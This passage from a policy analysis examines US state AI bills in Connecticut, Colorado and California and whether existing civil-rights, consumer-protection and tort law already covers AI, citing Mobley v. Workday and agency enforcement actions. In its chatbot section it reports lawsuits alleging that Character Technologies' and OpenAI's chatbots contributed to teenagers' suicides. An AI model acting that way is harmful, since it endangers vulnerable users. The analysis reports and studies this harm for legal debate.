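Some of the strongest criticism of SB 2 came from organisations that wanted a new law. The 2025 bill required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It would have presumed that a company had taken such care if the company met the bill's other requirements, which were largely procedural. Consumer Reports objected that this presumption would apply whether or not the system had discriminated.

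Older civil-rights laws are stricter than the AI statute, because being careful is not in itself a defence. Consumer Reports imagined an enforcer suing an employer over a biased hiring tool under both sets of laws. The employer might have complied with the AI statute but still broken employment law, which could confuse a jury. Over time, judges might also start to apply the weaker standard to the older statutes. EPIC shared this concern and called the presumption a "get-out-of-jail free" card. Both groups wanted an outright ban on discrimination instead.

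This was a prediction, and neither group cited a case where it had happened. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association was less worried because SB 2 had a savings clause, which preserved people's rights under existing law. If an AI lending system discriminated by gender, the association said, the borrower could still sue under credit-discrimination law. The clause would have protected that right, but it might not have stopped a judge from adopting the weaker standard. Workday, which sells human-resources software, supported both the duty of care and the presumption, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary.

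The definitions caused a similar problem. The 2024 bill defined algorithmic discrimination partly as "unjustified differential treatment or impact", but CDT pointed out that it didn't specify what would justify a difference. CDT wanted the bill to use Connecticut's existing definition of discrimination. The bill also let companies rely on an assessment of a "comparable" set of systems, whereas federal rules let an employer defending a hiring test use a study of another job only if the major work behaviours are substantially the same.

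The California coalition had much the same complaint about AB 1018, which tried to define disparate impact and disparate treatment in a sentence each after courts had spent decades developing them. So opponents and would-be supporters of these bills agreed that legislators should not redefine discrimination for AI. But CDT also wanted notice and explanation, while the coalition wanted the notice rules deleted. A statute can require notice and explanation without redefining discrimination, as Colorado's replacement act largely does.

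### What attorneys general wanted

The Connecticut attorney general's advisory that NetChoice cited against SB 5 followed similar guidance from the attorneys general of Massachusetts (April 2024), Oregon (December 2024), and New Jersey and California (both January 2025). These documents are good evidence that the officials who enforce existing laws believe those laws cover AI. They are weaker evidence against a new statute, because an attorney general can warn companies about current law and still want the legislature to add to it.

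In May 2025, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the state's new AI statute, SB 24-205, "problematic" and recommended delaying it by a year unless legislators could fix it before the session ended (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). He thought the legislature had moved too quickly and might put the state at a competitive disadvantage. He also said the duties on deployers would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

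Colorado Attorney General Weiser's views support the case against SB 24-205 as written, but he did not argue that existing law was enough. He suggested that deployers could start by disclosing when they use AI in consequential decisions, and that developers should be responsible for testing, with an exemption for start-ups. Disclosure and testing were also central to what the consumer groups wanted. In his September 2025 speech, *Towards Effective AI Governance*, Weiser said that legal and regulatory frameworks were in many ways still struggling to respond to the internet.

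His worry about enforcement also supports Consumer Reports' demand that people be able to sue under SB 2 themselves. The trade groups resisted this, but Consumer Reports thought that one busy office, left to enforce the law alone, might do very little.

### Laws that would only confirm the claim

If existing law already covers AI, a statute that merely confirms this should place very little burden on the trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers accepted that logic in 2024 when they offered to sponsor such a law.

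Connecticut Governor Lamont's bill, SB 1249, would clarify that using AI is not a defence for discrimination. The Connecticut Business & Industry Association's *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills* (2025) supported this clarification because it would not burden employers excessively.

A year later, NetChoice objected to SB 5's narrower version of the rule, under which using an automated tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint. NetChoice accepted that the purpose may have been to stop employers from blaming their software vendors. But it predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers and the human rights commission would read the clause as barring employers from using validated, audited tools as evidence that they had not intended to discriminate. Employers, it said, would then abandon tools that reduce bias and return to human screening.

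This fear is hard to reconcile with the rest of SB 5, under which an employer's bias testing can count in its favour. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim in the same letter that Connecticut's discrimination laws apply whether a person or an algorithm discriminates, which would mean that using an algorithm was never a defence.

In Colorado's August 2025 special session, Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have put something close to the existing-law argument into statute. SB25B-008, the *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026*, would have repealed the requirements of SB 24-205 and affirmed that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a company uses. A Senate committee rejected it 3 to 2 about ten minutes after Baisley began presenting it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025) lists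 no witnesses from the four trade groups or anyone else.

Other business and free-market groups were divided. The state's main business lobby chose only to "monitor" the bill, according to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session* (2025). *Colorado Risks Another Misstep on AI Rules*, a press release from the Consumer Choice Center, a free-market advocacy group, endorsed the idea. The trade groups' absence from the hearing may mean little, since the bill was unlikely to pass. MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law* noted that Democrats controlled both chambers and that Baisley, who was running for governor, might have intended the bill as a "show bill".

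HB25B-1008 got further and was more demanding. It would have required AI systems to comply with Colorado's consumer-protection and anti-discrimination acts, and required companies to tell people in some circumstances that they were dealing with AI. According to the Colorado General Assembly's draft, it would also have let people file civil-rights complaints against a developer whose system discriminated against them. CCIA and TechNet sought amendments, according to FastDemocracy's list of lobbying positions, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems* (2025). NetChoice and Chamber of Progress do not appear on the list. CDT also sought amendments, while AARP, the ACLU of Colorado and the state's AFL-CIO labour federation opposed the bill.

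The list doesn't include reasons, but the Colorado Chamber of Commerce said it wanted changes to the language on the responsibilities of developers and deployers. Businesses can agree that an old law applies to AI and still disagree about which company is responsible for a violation. A House committee approved the bill 8 to 5, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). The House postponed its final vote on 25 August, the last action recorded in Plural Policy's *HB 25B-1008* (2025).

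AARP, the ACLU and the AFL-CIO preferred SB25B-004, which would have replaced SB 24-205 with new disclosure duties enforceable under consumer-protection law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) shows that at the bill's hearing on 21 August, TechNet and CCIA asked for amendments, NetChoice opposed the bill and Consumer Reports supported it. The summary does not list Chamber of Progress as a witness.

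Talks on a compromise then failed over liability. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) said the changes some groups wanted would have exposed all businesses to higher legal risks than in any other state. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, reduced the bill to a delay of the 2024 act. CCIA supported that delay in its letter to Governor Polis.

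## How far existing law reaches in practice

### Discrimination without intent

The California Chamber of Commerce and its co-signers wrote that algorithmic discrimination is already illegal, but in the same letter they described limits in California law. Job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, but customers suing under the Unruh Act usually have to prove intent, as *Harris v. Capitol Growth Investors XIV* established in 1991. The signatories named two narrow exceptions: disability claims over conduct that also violates the Americans with Disabilities Act, and rare cases where a consistent pattern of harm implies intent.

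Suppose a screening tool passes 30% of one group and 18% of another, a ratio of 0.6. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) applies federal guidelines on hiring tests that generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The second group's pass rate would have to reach 24% to meet that threshold. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap is more than six standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. With 50 in each, 15 people pass in one group and nine in the other, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors, and the guidelines caution against relying on small numbers.

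If an employer used the tool on 2,000 applicants, a rejected applicant could sue based on those figures without showing that anyone intended to discriminate. The employer would then have to justify the tool. If a car-rental company used the same tool to choose its customers, and Unruh were the only civil-rights law that applied, a rejected customer with the same figures would usually lose unless she could show that the company meant to exclude her group. The coalition's claim is therefore right about the employer but mostly wrong about the rental company.

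Even for employers, the law's reach now depends heavily on who enforces it. Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) explains that in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. Before the order, the EEOC had cited its own guidance on hiring software in support of a lawsuit, but it later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025 the EEOC gave its field offices until the end of the month to close every investigation based on disparate impact alone. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that complainants received letters allowing them to sue, and that one of them, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC instead.

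The retreat continued on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Under the opinion's reading of the law, the employer in the example would need to show only that the tool was reasonable or useful, or that it served a valid business purpose. The applicant would have to prove that the tool directly caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that reduced it.

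The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule is known to have followed. A separate proposal would end employers' duty under the guidelines to keep the records a claimant would need, which show how their tests affect applicants by race, sex and ethnicity.

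Other agencies have dropped disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department did so in December 2025, and four more departments followed between May and July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August, Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) reported a similar move at the Federal Trade Commission.

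Private claimants can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, and states can still enforce their own laws. But when the trade groups told legislators that civil-rights law already covers algorithmic discrimination, they were relying on laws that the federal government has largely stopped enforcing where nobody intended to discriminate.

### Who answers for a vendor's software

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether discrimination law applies to companies that sell hiring software. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He sued under Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination. Workday replied that it was not his employer. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the court let the case proceed because Mobley had adequately alleged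 that Workday acted as its customers' agent.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim. She found that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people, and that its effect on applicants over 40 was an issue they shared. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* notes that Workday could ask her to reconsider after the two sides exchanged evidence.

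Workday then argued that the age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, but two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that applicants cannot bring such claims, HR Dive (2026) reported. An applicant in Chicago or Atlanta may therefore be unable to bring a claim that Lin allowed in San Francisco.

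Lin also dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint did not allege how the tools discriminated on that basis. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that screening software could detect either condition from an application. The claimants answered in an amended complaint that the tools used career gaps and patterns of medical leave that often go with such illnesses. They may be right, but applicants can't easily give details of a program they have never seen.

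The March ruling had also dismissed some California claims, with permission to amend. When Workday kept arguing that the state's civil-rights law did not apply, Lin called the position "odd" because it would expose a California company to the laws of all 50 states, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She let the California claims proceed in June (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*).

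On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse class certification for the other claims and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that two companies had built the three disputed features, that each customer chose whether to switch them on, and that there was no evidence its AI had scored the people who joined. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

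The rulings so far support the trade groups' claim that old statutes can apply to new software. But Mobley sued in 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The November dispute also supports the consumer groups' point about notice. To belong to the group bringing the age claims, applicants must show that the software processed their applications, and employers generally did not have to tell them this.

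### Chatbots that injure people

Tort claims against chatbot companies have moved faster. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. She alleged defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and violations of Florida's consumer-protection law.

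In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Conway declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had not based its motion on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply, so the ruling left that defence open. Section 230 may not apply well to chatbots, since a chatbot composes its own answers.

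Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement came before any trial, so Conway's decision remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, also alleging defective design and negligence. Seven more suits against the company followed that November. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and attributed it in part to his misuse of ChatGPT.

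*Garcia* is good evidence that a family can bring this kind of case without an AI statute. Whether such cases keep succeeding depends partly on the First Amendment, and the trade groups have an interest in how courts apply it. None of the four is known to have asked the courts in *Garcia* or *Mobley* to limit liability. But NetChoice and CCIA brought the cases behind *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), arguing that a platform's choices about which posts to show are protected expression. The Supreme Court largely accepted that principle for feeds like Facebook's and sent the cases back for further analysis.

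When xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, NetChoice extended the reasoning to AI, saying that every stage of development involves "subjective, protected editorial judgments". NetChoice was attacking a statute that it thought imposed the state's view of fairness, and a court could accept that argument and still allow an ordinary negligence claim. But if every stage of development is protected, developers would have a defence against claims like Garcia's, which rest on how a company designed its product.

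In July 2026 NetChoice (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission that the agency's existing powers prove there is already "a cop on the beat", and urged it to repeat the point so that state legislatures would not add rules. In the same comments, NetChoice asked the agency to narrow those powers. It wanted a safe harbour for good-faith safety measures, and no liability for a company when a business partner shaped a model's output without the company's knowledge and beyond its control. It reasoned that an AI lab can't see, audit or put a warning in every app built on its model.

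That is a fair objection to making AI labs write warnings for apps they have never seen, but it is also a request to limit the liability that NetChoice was citing to legislators as a reason not to act.

### Misuse by third parties

SB 1047 raised the question of what a developer owes to people attacked by someone else using its model. The bill's duty of reasonable care is close to the ordinary negligence standard. If negligence law already requires developers to take that care, this part of the bill added less than its opponents said; otherwise, existing law has a gap.

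In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his AI bill unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. In the same letter, it rejected Wiener's claim that developers already faced liability. It argued that tort law limits their liability because contracts govern most software use, and courts often bar negligence claims between contracting parties for purely financial loss. These arguments are compatible, since the first concerns attackers and the second concerns developers. But together they describe a law that punishes attackers and leaves developers with little liability, which is the gap Wiener wanted to close.

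The point about contracts matters less in a catastrophe, because people killed by a weapon never agreed to the developer's terms and their families' losses are not purely financial. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, concluded that developers already face considerable liability, especially if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices. They also found substantial uncertainty about how courts would apply the law.

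Most of that uncertainty concerns the attacker's role. A victim would have to show that the developer should have foreseen this kind of misuse and that a reasonable precaution would have prevented it. The developer would reply that the crime was the real cause of the harm. That defence does not always work, because making someone else's foreseeable crime easier can be negligent. But states differ on when a company must guard against crimes by strangers.

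The opponents probably overstated how much SB 1047 would change the standard of care. The bill's larger additions were duties that applied before any harm, such as the safety plan and outside audits. Andreessen Horowitz objected to these too, and to penalties of 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Amendments later in August 2024 restricted civil penalties mainly to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

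The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why damages alone can fail to deter harm. For example, a company worth $20 billion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It therefore has a financial reason to refuse a $1 billion precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

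Shavell's analysis also helps the trade groups, because it favors liability over regulation when companies know much more than officials about their risks and how to reduce them. This is plausible for frontier models. That knowledge gap is a reason to let developers design their own safety plans, but a weaker reason to require no plan, because there is still a limit to the damages a company can pay.

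### What enforcers have done

Agencies have brought real cases about AI under general law. They are few, and most came after somebody had noticed a problem.

| Date | Enforcer and company | Allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | EEOC, iTutorGroup | Software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over | $365,000 settlement |
| December 2023 | FTC, Rite Aid | Facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | Five-year ban on using it for surveillance |
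| September 2024 | Texas, Pieces Technologies | Misleading accuracy figures for software that summarises patients' records | Disclosure duties, no fine |
| September 2024 | FTC, DoNotPay | Untested claims about a "robot lawyer" | $193,000 settlement |
| September 2024 | FTC, Rytr | Writing tool could produce fake reviews | Order, which the FTC cancelled in December 2025 |
| July 2025 | Massachusetts, Earnest | Lending model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage | $2.5 million settlement, testing duties |
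| January 2026 | Kentucky, Character Technologies | Chatbots endangered children | Lawsuit filed |

The older laws work best against deception. Pieces had advertised to hospitals a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and Texas challenged the figure using only its ordinary consumer-protection law. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The DoNotPay and Rytr cases were two of the five actions that the FTC announced together as Operation AI Comply. The other three concerned schemes that promised customers easy income from online shops.

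Discrimination was harder to detect. The iTutorGroup case began after an applicant submitted the same details twice, changing only the date of birth, and got an interview as the younger candidate. That test reveals a fixed age limit, but it would rarely reveal discrimination by a model that weighs hundreds of facts about each person.

Massachusetts achieved more with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the default rate of each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers, and that the company had failed to test for such effects. The settlement required Earnest to set up controls and test its models. This is the trade groups' best example, because a state acted against unintentional algorithmic discrimination without an AI statute. But Earnest was required to start testing only after an investigation, and impact assessments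 were meant to avoid that delay.

The Rite Aid case suggests that the ban on unfair practices might even cover the car-rental company that the Unruh Act does not, since the FTC did not have to prove that the pharmacy chain intended to discriminate. But an unfairness case under federal law depends on an agency being willing to bring it. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order a year after making it final, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. There were good arguments against condemning a tool just because it could be misused, but the agency had changed its view of the statute without any change in the statute itself.

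### Who has looked for the gaps

Business groups have repeatedly asked for an official study of what existing law misses. In a veto request against Colorado's SB 24-205, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that no comprehensive analysis of regulatory gaps had preceded the bill. In *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions*, Pena (2026) proposed on behalf of the Partnership for New York City, a business organisation, that New York's attorney general lead a review of the state's civil-rights, labour and consumer laws to find out whether AI has created "a real, measurable enforcement gap".

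None of the four states is known to have published such a review. The attorneys general's advisories explain which laws apply to AI, but not where those laws fail. Colorado's task force, which reported in February 2025, focused on possible changes to SB 24-205. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 came closer. In June 2025 it recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection for frontier models, but it did not go through California's older statutes one by one.

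Pena's proposal is sensible but harder to carry out than it sounds. To measure how often software discriminates undetected, the attorney general would need the same company-held data that claimants struggle to get.
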